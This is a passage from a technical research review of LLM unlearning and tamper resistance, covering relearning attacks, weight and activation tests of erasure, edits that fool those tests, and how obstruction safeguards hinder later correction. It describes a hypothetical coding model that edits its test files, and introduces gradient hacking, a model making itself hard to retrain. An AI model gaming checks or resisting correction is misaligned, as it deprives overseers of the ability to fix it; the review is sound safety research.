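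| Model | Accuracy at start | 0.000001 | 0.000005 | 0.00001 | 0.00003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated Llama | 48% | 93 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| RepNoise | 33% | 47% at 510 | 40 | 30 | 33 |
| RMU | 26% | 56% at 510 | 40 | 30 | 23 |
| NPO | 28% | 51% at 510 | 66 | 40 | 46 |
| GradDiff | 23% | 44% at 510 | 223 | 70 | 50 |
| TAR | 29% | 31% at 510 | 126 | 66 | 66 |
| Strong filter | 41% | – | – | 48% at 510 | 126 |

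At the lowest learning rate, every unlearned model in the table looks resistant. At 0.00001, RepNoise needs only 10 more steps than untreated Llama to reach the target, and even TAR reaches it in 66. The filtered model is still at 48% after 510 steps. At 0.00003 it reaches the target, but takes about twice as long as TAR and more than 12 times as long as untreated Llama.

This is roughly what one would expect if the unlearned models still contain the knowledge and the filtered one does not. Retraining an obstructed model only has to get past the obstacle, so relearning should be slow at some settings but about as fast as an untreated model learns at a setting that avoids the obstacle. If the knowledge is absent, the model has to learn it from the training data, which should be slow with any optimizer and learning rate that work at all. Some settings don't work on any model. In the experiments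 by Chen and colleagues, even the never-taught model stayed exactly where it had started under SGD.

### Problems with the comparison

The filtered model's higher starting accuracy can't explain why it relearned slowly, since it began closer to the target than any of the unlearned models. The different base model is a bigger problem for the comparison, because the unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model answered only 53% of the questions correctly. To reach the 60% target, the filtered model has to do better than its own unfiltered version.

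The two families of models also need different learning rates. The blank cells in the table are rates too low for even the unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model to learn effectively, whereas untreated Llama still learns at 0.000001. The lowest useful rate for the filtered model is therefore 0.00001, ten times the lowest useful rate tested for Llama. At the lowest useful rate for each model, RepNoise, RMU and TAR also miss the target. TAR takes 126 steps at five times its lowest rate, and the filtered model takes 126 at three times its own. So the sweep alone distinguishes missing knowledge from obstructed relearning much less well than it first seems to.

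The filtered model needed only 126 steps here, which is also surprising because it resisted 10,000 steps in the original study. The type of training data probably accounts for much of the difference. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) reports that how well relearning works varies considerably with the format of the retraining data, even when the information is the same. Rosati and colleagues trained on multiple-choice questions from the same benchmark as the test, which can teach a model to exploit cues in the answer options. A model that got every guessable question right and stayed at the strong filter's 34.7% on the others would already score 55%, so reaching 60% doesn't require learning much biology.

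Other settings also sped up the filtered model's relearning. At a learning rate of 0.00001, where it had failed before, it passed 60% in around 200 steps once Rosati and colleagues computed each gradient on 160 questions instead of six. They suggest that pretraining on filtered data might obfuscate gradients in the same way as the image defenses of 2018. But if each step was one update, the model saw about 32,000 questions, counting repeats, compared with about 3,000 in the failed run. The extra training could explain the improvement without obfuscated gradients. Optimizers that take account of curvature also overcame the filtered model's resistance easily, although Rosati and colleagues give no figures.

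### Rescaling the filtered and unfiltered models

A fairer test compares the filtered model with its own unfiltered version. In *Removing Information Content*, Rosati and colleagues ran this comparison using plain gradient descent on small batches, and also rescaled weights in both models. In a Transformer, attention decides which earlier tokens matter by multiplying a "query" by a "key". Multiplying the query weights by 8 and dividing the key weights by 8 leaves every product the same, so the model gives the same answers. But under plain gradient descent, this has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate for the keys by 64 and dividing the learning rate for the queries by 64.

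The table shows the results of 293 updates, with accuracy averaged over three runs.

| Model | Query weights multiplied by | Median updates to 60% on training questions | Final accuracy, training questions | Final accuracy, new questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 1 | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Unfiltered | 1/24 | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| Filtered | 1 | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered | 8 | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |

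With a multiplier of 1/24, the unfiltered model learned more slowly than the filtered one, even though it had kept all its knowledge. Someone who saw only these two learning curves would probably conclude that the unfiltered model was the one that lacked the knowledge. Rescaling the filtered model removed its disadvantage on the training questions and more than half of its disadvantage on new ones.

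The evidence is too weak to support Rosati and colleagues' conclusion that filtering may provide little or no tamper resistance once parameterization is taken into account. The table compares a rescaled filtered model with an unfiltered model in its original form, but a fair comparison would give each model the scaling at which it learns fastest. Even with rescaling, the filtered model's accuracy on new questions was six points lower, though with three runs this could be chance. The experiment also covers only a short attack with test questions, so it doesn't explain why the filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of training on papers or why training on Wikipedia articles restored nothing. It does show that a model can have the knowledge and still learn more slowly than a model known to lack it.

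### Comparisons under the same attack

Other teams have compared filtering with unlearning under the same attack. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), a model treated with RMU recovered the unfiltered model's performance within 50 steps, while a strictly filtered model took 350. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) studied medical knowledge in models with up to 1.8 billion weights. At the largest size, recovery took 1.5 times as many training tokens as with RMU when the filter removed whole medical documents, and 13 times as many when it removed individual medical tokens. This difference is expected if the knowledge is absent, because a more thorough filter leaves the model more to learn.

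But developers can make a model learn a subject even more slowly than if they had only filtered it out of the training data. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed medical documents from the pretraining data and used some of them to suppress medical knowledge. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they used these documents for one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. They then measured how many tokens of medical papers each model had to train on to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model, letting the attacker use the best learning rate and schedule for each model.

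For models with about a billion weights, relearning took 0.10 million tokens after filtering alone and 2.09 million after filtering plus suppression, over 20 times as many. Applying RMU to the filtered model afterward raised the number only from 0.10 million to 0.15 million. All three amounts are far smaller than the 305 million tokens used in the *Deep Ignorance* attack, probably because a model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their style before it learns much medicine.

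Suppression may have removed medical knowledge that the document filter missed, which would explain some of the extra training needed for relearning. By the end of the attack, the suppressed model did about as well on medical exam questions as a model trained with individual medical tokens filtered out, which fits this explanation. But relearning after token filtering took only about twice as many tokens as after document filtering, so leftover knowledge is unlikely to explain the whole twentyfold increase. The rest may come from having to reverse training that pushed the model away from medical text, which a model that had never seen the subject would not need to do.

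## Tests of weights and representations

Relearning speed depends on the optimizer, the data and even the scaling of the weights. In 2026, several research teams instead looked for evidence of erasure inside the model by comparing its weights, gradients and activations before and after unlearning. But most of them validated their measures with relearning tests, so a high score may only predict slow relearning rather than show erasure.

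### Where the weights changed

Chen and colleagues propose a score, the Forget-Retain Alignment Gap (FRAG), that predicts how well an unlearned model will resist relearning. FRAG is based on which weights moved during unlearning. Earlier work used the total distance between the old and new weights, but random damage can move weights just as far as unlearning does.

Each weight in a layer multiplies the signal from one input channel. Let x_f be the typical size of that signal on the forget set and x_r its size on the retain set. Every original weight W then gets two importance ratings:

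F = |W| · x_f / x_r

R = |W| · x_r / x_f

If D is the list of squared weight changes, then

FRAG = cos(F, D) − cos(R, D)

Suppose a layer has two weights, both equal to 1. The first channel is four times as strong on the forget set as on the retain set, and the reverse is true of the second, so F is (4, 0.25) and R is (0.25, 4). An edit that changes only the first weight scores 0.94, and an edit that changes both equally scores 0.

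A weight's gradient is proportional to the signal in its channel, so training on the retain set hardly moves weights whose channels are active only on the forget set. An edit to those weights therefore survives this training whether or not it removed anything. Chen and colleagues add that the argument weakens when the attacker also trains on the forget set, because those channels then become active.

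Calculating FRAG takes 25 seconds for a model with a billion weights, compared with about 30 minutes for Chen and colleagues' shortest relearning attack. FRAG also differed sharply between two changes that moved the weights of a 14-billion-weight Qwen model by similar distances. Random noise moved them by 404 units, and a pruning method that Chen and colleagues designed moved them by 443. Despite the distance, the noise had removed very little, since accuracy on hazardous cybersecurity questions fell only from 58% to 56%. FRAG was 0.004 for the noise and 0.092 for the pruning.

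Across 30 unlearned models, the reported rank correlation with the amount of text recovered is −0.78 for FRAG and −0.36 for distance. At −1, a higher score would always mean less recovery. Without the models made with the paper's own pruning method, the correlations are −0.74 and −0.10.

The paper's results for individual models do not support such a large advantage. For the twelve smaller models left after that exclusion, those results give the reported correlation of −0.36 for distance, but only about −0.3 for FRAG, not the reported −0.85. Rounding created ties in the published scores, but no way of breaking them makes the FRAG correlation much stronger than −0.4. Among the four methods that change all the weights, RMU had the highest average FRAG at both model sizes and also recovered the most. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that FRAG separates pruning from such methods much better than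 it ranks those methods against each other.

They also varied the retraining. The table shows extraction strength for models that had unlearned fictitious biographies and for a model never taught them. Each run made one pass through the data, except the last, which made ten.

| Retraining | Never taught | RMU | NPO | Pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.060 | 0.035 | 0.085 | 0.062 |
| AdamW, 0.00001 | 0.068 | 0.461 | 0.137 | 0.120 |
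| AdamW, 0.00002 | 0.103 | 0.611 | 0.259 | 0.178 |
| AdamW, 0.00005 | 0.135 | 0.358 | 0.270 | 0.207 |
| Adagrad, 0.0001 | 0.083 | 0.597 | 0.208 | 0.137 |
| AdamW, 0.00001, ten passes | 0.365 | 0.999 | 0.820 | 0.752 |

The pruned model, which FRAG rates highest, had the lowest extraction strength of the three unlearned models after retraining at each of these settings. But after ten passes its extraction strength was twice that of the never-taught model, although both had started at about the same level. The pruned model had probably kept much of what it was supposed to forget. Pruning had also cut its general utility to 0.405, compared with 0.593 for the never-taught model.

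### Separating targeted change from general damage

TRIAGE, the evaluation framework by Ataee and Triantafillou, is better at detecting a broken model. Its main measure, Concept Fisher (CoFi), is the squared gradient of each weight, averaged over a set of texts. It estimates how sensitive the loss on those texts is to each weight. The CoFi shift compares these values before and after unlearning:

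shift = 100% · ‖CoFi before − CoFi after‖ / ‖CoFi before‖

A second measure, CHess, does the same with the curvature along each weight. Ataee and Triantafillou calculate both on three sets of texts: the forget set, texts from the same field that the model should still know, and general text from Wikipedia.

CoFi alone determines which of four classes a model falls into. A model is a "no-op" if every shift is below 1.5%. It is "globally destructive" if the shift on general text exceeds 1% and is at least three-quarters of the larger of the shifts on the forget set and the related texts. Any other model is "partially localized" if the shift is larger on the forget set than on the related texts, and "collateral dominant" otherwise.

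The table shows five of the twelve methods applied to Llama-3.1-8B. The last column shows how many percentage points of accuracy the model regained on hazardous biology and cybersecurity questions after a short relearning attack.

| Method | Class | Shift, forget set | Shift, related texts | Shift, general text | Accuracy regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obliviate | No-op | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.93 | 0.6 |
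| RMU | Partially localized | 7.05 | 6.04 | 0.24 | 27.4 |
| NPO | Collateral dominant | 6.06 | 12.24 | 1.85 | 15.9 |
| DPO | Collateral dominant | 7.60 | 17.82 | 0.22 | 5.9 |
| Gradient ascent | Globally destructive | 4.17 | 6.86 | 15.26 | 0.0 |

The large shift on general text suggests that gradient ascent broke the model, although it looks perfectly resistant when judged by relearning alone. That shift is weak evidence by itself because its 95% margin is ±16.1, but accuracy on general questions also fell from 66% to 27%, close to guessing.

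Knowledge can survive even when training damages the whole model. Gradient ascent also reduced Zephyr-7B's accuracy to roughly chance on both hazardous and general questions, and TRIAGE again classed the result as globally destructive. The same relearning attack still restored 17 points of accuracy on the hazardous questions.

TRIAGE does not distinguish removal from suppression. In all five Llama models that shifted substantially on the forget set but little on general text, biology accuracy returned to within about a point of the original 69.8%. DPO had lowered accuracy only slightly, so there was little to regain.

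Ataee and Triantafillou report a correlation of 0.65 between the shift on the forget set and the accuracy regained. The three no-op models, which had almost no shift and nothing to recover, probably account for much of this correlation. Among the five models with targeted changes, the DPO model had the largest shift and regained the least accuracy. The researchers describe a large shift as evidence of structural change, not proof of removal.

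CHess could in principle detect a defense that works by raising curvature, but it is noisy. On the forget set it shifted by about 22% even for the no-op models, so only a much larger change would be distinguishable from noise.

### Paths between models

Separately trained networks can often be joined by a path through weight space along which the loss stays low, a phenomenon called mode connectivity. In *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, Cheng and Amiri (2026) apply this idea to unlearned models by looking for paths along which the loss stays low on the retain set and high on the forget set.

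The simplest path is a straight line. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the weights of the two models, the model a fraction t of the way along has weights

(1 − t)θ₁ + tθ₂

A curved path also passes near a middle point, which the researchers train to keep the losses at the levels they want. They test 16 models along each path. A barrier is a stretch of the path where the models do worse than both of the models at the ends.

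Cheng and Amiri tested models at points along a straight line between the weights of an original model and those of its unlearned version. The models behaved much like the original for a large part of the path. Word-for-word recall of the forgotten text fell before the ability to answer questions about it, which they describe as suppressing first and unlearning later. But they measured both through the models' answers, and a model can stop answering questions about information still stored in its weights.

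Cheng and Amiri's comparison with models retrained from scratch without the forget set is more relevant to removal. For most unlearned models, forgetting performance did not change smoothly along a straight line between their weights and those of the retrained model, even if their general ability was similar. Cheng and Amiri conclude that most unlearning methods, with the exception of NPO, do not reproduce the mechanisms of a retrained model.

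A smooth path does not prove removal, however. In the retraining experiments by Chen and colleagues, which used the same fictitious biographies as this comparison, the NPO model recovered far more text after ten passes than the never-taught model did. Models along a path can also differ even when their level of forgetting is steady. On one smooth path between RMU models, the usual measures of forgetting hardly changed, while a measure of whether the model leaks which texts it trained on ranged from −100 to +100.

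Chen and colleagues tried a related test and found no barrier between the original model and any of 42 unlearned models, so the test could not rank them.

Cheng and Amiri also averaged the weights of five models along a path between NPO models. The averaged model resisted retraining on Wikipedia text better than an ordinary NPO model, which they attribute to a smoother loss. They report that averaging lowered accuracy on hazardous cybersecurity questions from 24.1% to 21.5%. Both figures are below the 25% expected from guessing, so the difference is not evidence of deeper forgetting.

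### Which activations come back

Unlearning may be easy to reverse because it changes the wrong part of a model's activations. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined this using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which activations vary most. A few dominant components account for most of the variation on the forget set, and many minor components account for the rest.

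Let h_o, h_u and h_r be the activations of the original, unlearned and retrained models, and v a component. The recovery ratio is

[(h_u − h_r) · v] / [(h_u − h_o) · v]

A score of 1 means that retraining completely reversed the change unlearning made along a component, and 0 means that it reversed none of it. In Llama-3.1-8B, unlearning mainly changed the dominant components, and retraining often reversed more than 90% of the change there. It reversed much less of the change along the minor components.

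Xiao and colleagues derive an approximate formula for this. If σ² is a component's variance, T the number of retraining steps and c a constant, the recovery ratio is about

1 − e^(−cσ²T)

By the time a dominant component has recovered 99%, a component with a hundredth of its variance has recovered only about 4.5%.

They therefore designed an unlearning method that leaves the dominant components out of the loss and concentrates on the minor ones. To test it, they unlearned a set of facts, retrained the model on 80% of them and measured the average probability it gave to correct answers about the other 20%. The strongest version combined the method with CIR, an earlier technique that filters the unlearning gradients. For cybersecurity, the score after retraining was 32.6% with the combination and 38.9% with CIR alone, up from about 24% in both cases. Without CIR, adding the method to RMU lowered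 the score only from 54.6% to 53.9%, close to the original model's 57.6%.

The paper offers two explanations for the resistance, and they have opposite implications. The first is that CIR puts the forgetting in directions of low curvature, where gradient descent reverses it slowly. This is obstruction, like the slow recovery of weight B in the two-weight example, and an optimizer that takes longer steps in flat directions should overcome it.

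The other explanation is that minor components hold details specific to each example. If so, retraining on some facts would give no consistent signal for restoring the details of others, however long it continued. The method would then be closer to removal, at least for the facts left out of the retraining.

Results from a stronger attack slightly favor this second explanation. Xiao and colleagues trained the unlearned models to reproduce the original model's activations on the 80%. On the remaining cybersecurity facts, a model unlearned by gradient ascent rose from 25.2% to 58.6%, the CIR model from 19.1% to 35.8%, and the version with the new method only from 25.8% to 28.7%. But this attack also relies on gradient training, so flat directions could slow it too.

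Activation swaps avoid the problem because they involve no training. In *Where, What, and How to Forget*, Das and Roy (2026) use them to locate a hazardous ability before unlearning it. They run a model on a hazardous question and a similar harmless one, then copy one module's activations from the harmless run into the hazardous run. If the model's preference for the correct answer drops, the ability depended on that module. Copying in the other direction tests whether the module's activations are enough to raise that preference. In Qwen3-8B, the top 20% of modules accounted for about 58% of the total effect.

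A tester could adapt this by copying activations from the original model into the unlearned one. If the unlearned model then answered correctly, that would show that its later layers can still use the knowledge. But the copied activations might contain the knowledge themselves, so the test would provide little evidence of whether the earlier layers had lost it.

### An edit that removes nothing

An edit that leaves every answer unchanged should not pass a good test of removal. SpecDef is one such edit, and Llama models allow a simpler one. In each feed-forward layer, a hidden unit multiplies two signals, one of which comes from its "up" weights, and passes on the product through its "down" weights. Dividing a unit's up weights by 100 and multiplying its down weights by 100 leaves the layer's output exactly the same.

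None of the four main papers reports trying its test on such an edit, so the analysis here relies on their definitions rather than on experiments. For a unit with one up weight and one down weight, both equal to 1, the edit produces weights of 0.01 and 100. Their product is still 1, but the weights have moved a distance of about 99, so a test based on raw distance fails.

FRAG can also give a misleading score if someone rescales only the units that are active mainly on the forget set. In the earlier two-weight layer, raising the first weight from 1 to 100 scores 0.94, the same as setting it to zero. FRAG uses the edited weights but takes all its activations from the original model, so it can't detect that the answers are unchanged.

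TRIAGE would register a huge change because the gradient of the up weight becomes 100 times as large, and its squared gradient 10,000 times as large. If the edit covered every unit, the shifts would be very large on all three sets of texts, and TRIAGE would class the model as globally destructive. The framework also records perplexity, which would not have changed, and that mismatch would reveal the edit. An edit limited to units active on the forget set is harder to detect because it could pass for localized unlearning, especially in a model that had also learned to withhold its answers.

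Multiplying each gradient by its weight before squaring would cancel this kind of rescaling, since 0.01 × 100 is 1. It would not cancel the effect of SpecDef, which stretches combinations of weights.

A straight path between the two models is also misleading. Halfway along it, the weights are 0.505 and 50.5, and their product is 25.5 instead of 1, so two models with identical answers would appear to have a high barrier between them. A curved path that keeps the product at 1 has no barrier, but a curve with only one trained middle point can only approximate it.

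Comparing activations still works after the edit. Xiao and colleagues record the output of each feed-forward layer, which the edit leaves the same, so their comparison would correctly show no change. Activation swaps outside the edited layers still work for the same reason. Testers have to avoid measuring the signal between the up and down weights, because the edit shrinks it to a hundredth of its old size. The recovery ratio no longer works, because it requires retraining. If a model had suppressed a behavior and the edit then blocked retraining, the ratio would stay near 0, which Xiao and colleagues interpret as robust unlearning.

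Testers could also put the weights into a standard form before testing, for instance by rescaling each unit until its up and down weights are equally large. That would turn weights of 0.01 and 100 back into 1 and 1. Other function-preserving edits would need their own standard forms.

### Cheap warning signs

One sign of obstruction that takes very little compute to check is an abnormal gradient norm at the first step of retraining. In the rescaled unit, the norm rises from about 1.4 to 100 for the same error in the output, and Qi and colleagues found enormous gradients in the first steps of attacks on TAR. The norm is best measured on retained text, because unlearning raises the loss on the forget set, which can enlarge the gradient there without any obstruction. If the loss on retained text is normal but the gradient is a hundred times its usual size, the model's weights are probably badly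 scaled. A normal gradient does not rule out obstruction, since some defenses make the loss too flat instead of too steep.

Another sign is a result that depends sharply on the random seed, as it did in attacks on TAR that differed only in the order of the training examples. The learning rate can have a similar effect. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, doubling AdamW's lowest rate brought back much of the RMU model's forgotten text, but raised the never-taught model's extraction strength only from 0.062 to 0.068. The comparison with a never-taught model is needed because any model will fail to learn if the learning rate is too low.

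The choice of training data also made a large difference. The RMU model stayed near 0.04 when Chen and colleagues trained it on only the forgotten biographies or only the retained data, but reached 0.461 when they trained it on both. The number of steps may explain some of the difference, since the run on the forgotten biographies had only about 50.

### Training against the tests

Once a test is public, developers can train models to pass it, which is Goodhart's law again. Two of these papers already come close to this. The pruning method by Chen and colleagues selects weights using the same importance ratings as FRAG, so its good score is unsurprising. Xiao and colleagues found that retraining rarely reverses changes to minor components, then built a method that concentrates its changes in those components.

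Changes that raise FRAG can also badly damage a model, so FRAG is a poor target to maximize on its own. When Chen and colleagues increased the share of weights they pruned from 0.5% to 10%, FRAG rose from 0.015 to 0.024 while utility fell from 0.544 to 0.143.

Keeping part of a test private helps in some cases. Ataee and Triantafillou note that CoFi depends on the texts used to calculate it and may miss knowledge that appears only with other kinds of prompts. A tester could therefore use undisclosed texts and change them for each model. Undisclosed texts would protect FRAG less, because a developer with other texts on the same subject could probably find most of the same weights.

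## When obstruction also blocks later correction

Training a model to cheat and training it to stop cheating both work through gradient updates. A safeguard that makes these updates slow or unstable regardless of the data therefore obstructs the developer's corrections as well as an attacker's retraining.

### A reward hack that was there first

Rosati and colleagues suggest using curvature control against reward hacking, but SpecDef blocks all training, so a developer would have to apply it after reinforcement learning is finished. By then the model may have learned a hack that nobody has noticed.

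Suppose a coding model has learned to edit its test files and the detector missed it. Applying SpecDef doesn't change the model's answers, so the model still cheats. When someone discovers the cheating, the usual remedy is more training, for instance with a penalty for each attempt, and that training now runs into the same steep loss as an attacker's. Rosati and colleagues tested SpecDef against training on unwanted material, not against corrective training, but the method doesn't depend on what the training data contain.

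In the two-weight example, suppose the developer now chooses the targets for both weights. Weight A is correct except for a rounding error of one millionth. Weight B carries the hack, and its error is 1. Before the edit, correcting B at a learning rate of 0.1 takes 44 steps. After the edit to A, each step multiplies A's error by −999, so the rounding error grows to about 1 in two steps and almost 1,000 in three. The developer has to lower the rate to 0.0001 to keep A's error from growing, even though A needed no training. Correcting B then takes about 46,050 steps, the same number as relearning the old behavior took.

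The correction avoids this only if its loss does not depend on A. A's slope is then always zero, so A stays where it is and B again takes 44 steps. With SpecDef, every input passes through the edited matrices, so a correction can hardly avoid using them. A more selective method would create difficult curvature only for the unwanted task.

### Poor conditioning for one task

Model immunization is meant to make a model hard to fine-tune for one task but not for others. Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, do this with the condition number, the ratio of the highest curvature to the lowest. They study linear probing, in which a user freezes the part of the model that extracts features and trains only a linear layer on top of it.

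In their theory, the feature extractor is a matrix θ. If X holds a task's inputs, Y the correct answers and w the weights of the new layer, training minimizes ‖Xθw − Y‖². Apart from a constant factor, the Hessian is

H = θᵀKθ, where K = XᵀX

K describes how strongly the inputs vary in each direction. Tasks with different inputs have different K matrices, so the same θ can give them different condition numbers.

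Suppose K has 4 and 1 on its diagonal for the primary task, 1 and 4 for the blocked task, and zeros elsewhere. Both condition numbers are 4. If θ doubles the second feature, the primary task's curvatures become 4 and 4, with a condition number of 1, and the blocked task's become 1 and 16, with a condition number of 16. With the learning rate set to one divided by the highest curvature, an error in the flattest direction took 17 steps to fall below 1% in either task before the change. It now takes one step in the primary task and 72 in the blocked task.

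To find such a θ, Zheng and colleagues minimize a weighted sum of the primary task's ordinary loss and two penalties. If σ stands for the singular values of a task's Hessian, the penalties are

- primary task: ½(σ²max − mean of σ²)
- blocked task: 1 / [½(mean of σ² − σ²min)]

The primary task's penalty is zero when all its curvatures are equal. The blocked task's penalty shrinks as its lowest curvature falls further below the average.

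One test used data on house sales. The primary task was predicting lot size, and predicting sale price was a harmless stand-in for the blocked task. The table shows how many times larger each condition number was with the feature extractor than without it. The relative immunization ratio is the blocked task's figure divided by the primary task's. IMMA is an older method that simulates the attacker's training.

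| Method | Blocked task | Primary task | Relative immunization ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked-task penalty alone | 90.0 | 72.4 | 1.2 |
| IMMA | 7.1 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| Optimizing the condition numbers directly | 1.5 | 0.016 | 92.6 |
| Full method | 18.9 | 0.053 | 356.2 |

The blocked-task penalty alone made both tasks much harder to train, similar to the effect of SpecDef. The full method made the blocked task harder to train and the primary task easier.

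The effect was weaker in deep networks, which the theory does not cover. When the blocked task was recognizing car models, the ratio was 3.5 for one image network and 34.5 for another. Accuracy on the primary task fell from 68.2% to 62.4% in the first network and rose slightly in the second.

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) point out in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* that a high condition number also does not guarantee slow training. In the example above, an error that lies only in the steepest direction disappears in one step. Their method, BECON, therefore adds a term that penalizes the model if one small step of harmful training would lower the harmful loss. This pushes the model onto a plateau where the gradients of the harmful loss are small.

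Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on a dataset that was four-fifths school mathematics and one-fifth harmful examples. The ordinary model then gave harmful responses to 23.9% of malicious prompts. The condition-number terms alone lowered this to 20.1%, the plateau term alone to 10.4%, and both together to 3.7%. The protection wore off with longer attacks. When the training data was entirely harmful, the harmful share rose from 1.0% after five passes to 52.5% after 100, close to TAR's 54.9%. They conclude that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning but does not prevent it.

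Training the BECON model on harmless tasks still mostly worked. It scored 93.5% on a sentiment task (versus 93.9% for the ordinary model), 88.5% on sorting news stories (versus 84.1%), and 16.0% on school mathematics (versus 18.2%).

### Corrections that resemble the blocked task

None of those harmless tasks is a correction, which matters because Zheng and colleagues' Hessian contains the inputs X but not the answers Y. Suppose the blocked task pairs certain questions with harmful answers, and the correction pairs the same questions with refusals. Both tasks have the same K, and so the same condition number for any θ. In the example, the correction could also take 72 steps, and the relative immunization ratio between the blocked task and this correction would be exactly 1. Reward hacking has the same structure, since the honest solution and the cheat both respond to the same programming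 problem.

Zheng and colleagues overstate a broader limit when they say that no θ can block one task and help the other if the singular vectors of the two K matrices line up in order of size. For example, the vectors line up if K is diagonal with entries 100 and 1 for the primary task and 2 and 1 for the blocked task. Multiplying the second feature by 10 still lowers the primary task's condition number from 100 to 1 and raises the blocked task's from 2 to 50. When the inputs are identical, however, no choice of θ can separate the tasks.

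Researchers' usual definitions of a good defense don't cover this problem. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) includes trainability among its four conditions, but defines it on harmless data and makes it optional. *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) requires that users can still adapt the model to tasks unrelated to the blocked ability. Correcting a behavior is closely related to the behavior itself, so a method could meet either requirement and still make the correction very slow.

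Some selective methods may do better because their effect depends on the direction of training. Reversing direction along a line changes the sign of the slope but leaves the curvature the same. SEAM makes the harmful and benign gradients oppose each other, so a step toward the harmful answers raises the benign loss and the reverse step would lower it. SEAM might therefore help a correction that only pushes away from the harmful answers. But this estimate holds only for small steps, and real corrective training also teaches new answers.

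The gate in *Gradient Immunity* seems more likely to block later correction. It detects harmful examples by their hidden states, and a corrective example that starts with the same question may have hidden states similar enough for the gate to discard its gradient too.

Tamper-resistance training can also protect unwanted behavior. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) used it to make such a behavior outlast some later training.

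### Measuring corrective trainability

Developers could measure how much a safeguard interferes with correction. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, argue that a safe system must behave acceptably now and remain correctable later. They focus mainly on agents that modify how they learn, but one of their proposed tests would suit any model. The tester checks whether the model can unlearn a chosen behavior within a fixed budget of examples and compute. They want developers to report the results under "Assessed Correctability" in the model card, the document that describes a model's properties and limits.

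The experimental evidence is thin. On a small artificial classification task, training beyond a set limit left accuracy at about 92%, but the improvement produced by a fixed correction fell from 0.0050 to 0.0044. The margin of error on each improvement figure was more than 0.003, which is larger than the 0.0006 difference between them.

To test a safeguard this way, a developer needs a known behavior to correct. The developer could train two copies of a model to give the wrong answers that planted hints suggest, add the safeguard to one copy, and then give both the same corrective training. The developer has to train in the bad habit before adding the safeguard, because an effective safeguard might prevent the model from learning it.

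The correction slowdown is the number of training steps the safeguarded copy needs to learn the correction, divided by the number the copy without the safeguard needs. The developer can report it next to the relearning slowdown. In the two-weight example, both slowdowns are about 1,047, so the edit hinders the developer as much as the attacker. A selective safeguard would greatly slow relearning but have a correction slowdown close to 1. The tester should try several learning rates and also check the corrected model on new kinds of questions, because the correction may work only on examples like those in its training data.

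Unprotected models need this test too, since ordinary training can make a model harder to correct. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) points out that networks can gradually lose plasticity, the ability to keep learning, and corrective fine-tuning may then stop working. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) examines language models that improved little with reinforcement learning after training for too long on example answers. Their gradients were large but produced little useful change in the weights. One of the paper's remedies is to merge the overtrained model with its base version.

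### Keeping a way to correct the model

The simplest precaution is to keep the checkpoint from before the safeguard was applied. If a fault turns up, the developer can correct that copy and apply the safeguard again, which is quick with SpecDef but slow with TAR. The old checkpoint is less useful if the safeguarded model has since learned other things, because the developer would have to repeat that training. This could easily happen with a selective safeguard, but not with SpecDef, which prevents such training. People who don't have the old checkpoint also can't correct the model this way.

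Reversing a known edit doesn't require an old checkpoint. Anyone can merge SpecDef's paired matrices, or undo a linear feature extractor θ by multiplying its output by the inverse of θ, if it has one. TAR, SEAM and BECON change the weights through training, so they have no comparably simple inverse. An edit that is easy for the developer to reverse is usually easy for an attacker to reverse too. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues mention cryptographic methods that prevent unauthorized changes to the weights, which could in principle let the developer make corrections while blocking attackers' changes.

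A developer can also obstruct only the copy it releases. The developer does all training and testing on an unobstructed model, then runs SpecDef once on the copy, just before release. The internal model stays correctable. It has no protection against learning reward hacks during training, but SpecDef could not usefully provide that protection anyway.

### Weights that nobody can recall

Losing the ability to correct a model may not seem to matter when the model is openly released. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, nobody can roll back every copy of a model once its weights are public. A company that hosts a closed model can fix it for all users at once, but an open-weight developer cannot make anyone install an update. On this view, obstruction hardly limits the developer, who already could not correct the released copies and can still build a corrected version from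 the original checkpoint.

After a model is released, people other than its developer may need to correct their copies. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) identifies distribution platforms and the organizations that deploy a model as the main remaining points of control after release. If a company finds that its copy of an obstructed model cheats, it may be unable to train the cheating out and have to wait for the developer to release a new version. It would then have to repeat any adaptation it had made for its own work.

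Obstruction may also hinder these users more than it hinders attackers. Li and colleagues tested four immunization methods, including Zheng and colleagues', and found that protection weakened substantially when the training settings differed from those the designers had assumed. A determined attacker will look for such settings, while a company using a standard fine-tuning program may conclude that nobody can fix the model. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues also anticipated that if a defense blocks harmless training, people with no harmful intentions will want to remove it.

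Obstruction is therefore easiest to justify for openly released models when it targets a narrow ability, such as knowledge of biological weapons, that few legitimate users need to train on. The case for it is weakest when a model stays on its developer's servers, because outsiders cannot retrain the model unless they steal the weights or the developer offers fine-tuning as a service, and the developer can still correct it for every user.

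## What engineered resistance says about gradient hacking

In every case so far, people made the model hard to retrain, whether or not they meant to. Some alignment researchers worry that a model could one day make itself hard to retrain. That would be a form of gradient hacking, in which a model influences, through its own computation or outputs, how gradient-based training changes it. There is no convincing evidence that this has happened in ordinary supervised training, where the developer chooses the data in advance, so most of the discussion is theoretical. Tamper-resistance research provides indirect evidence by showing how hard it is to build such resistance on purpose.

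### From a footnote to a taxonomy

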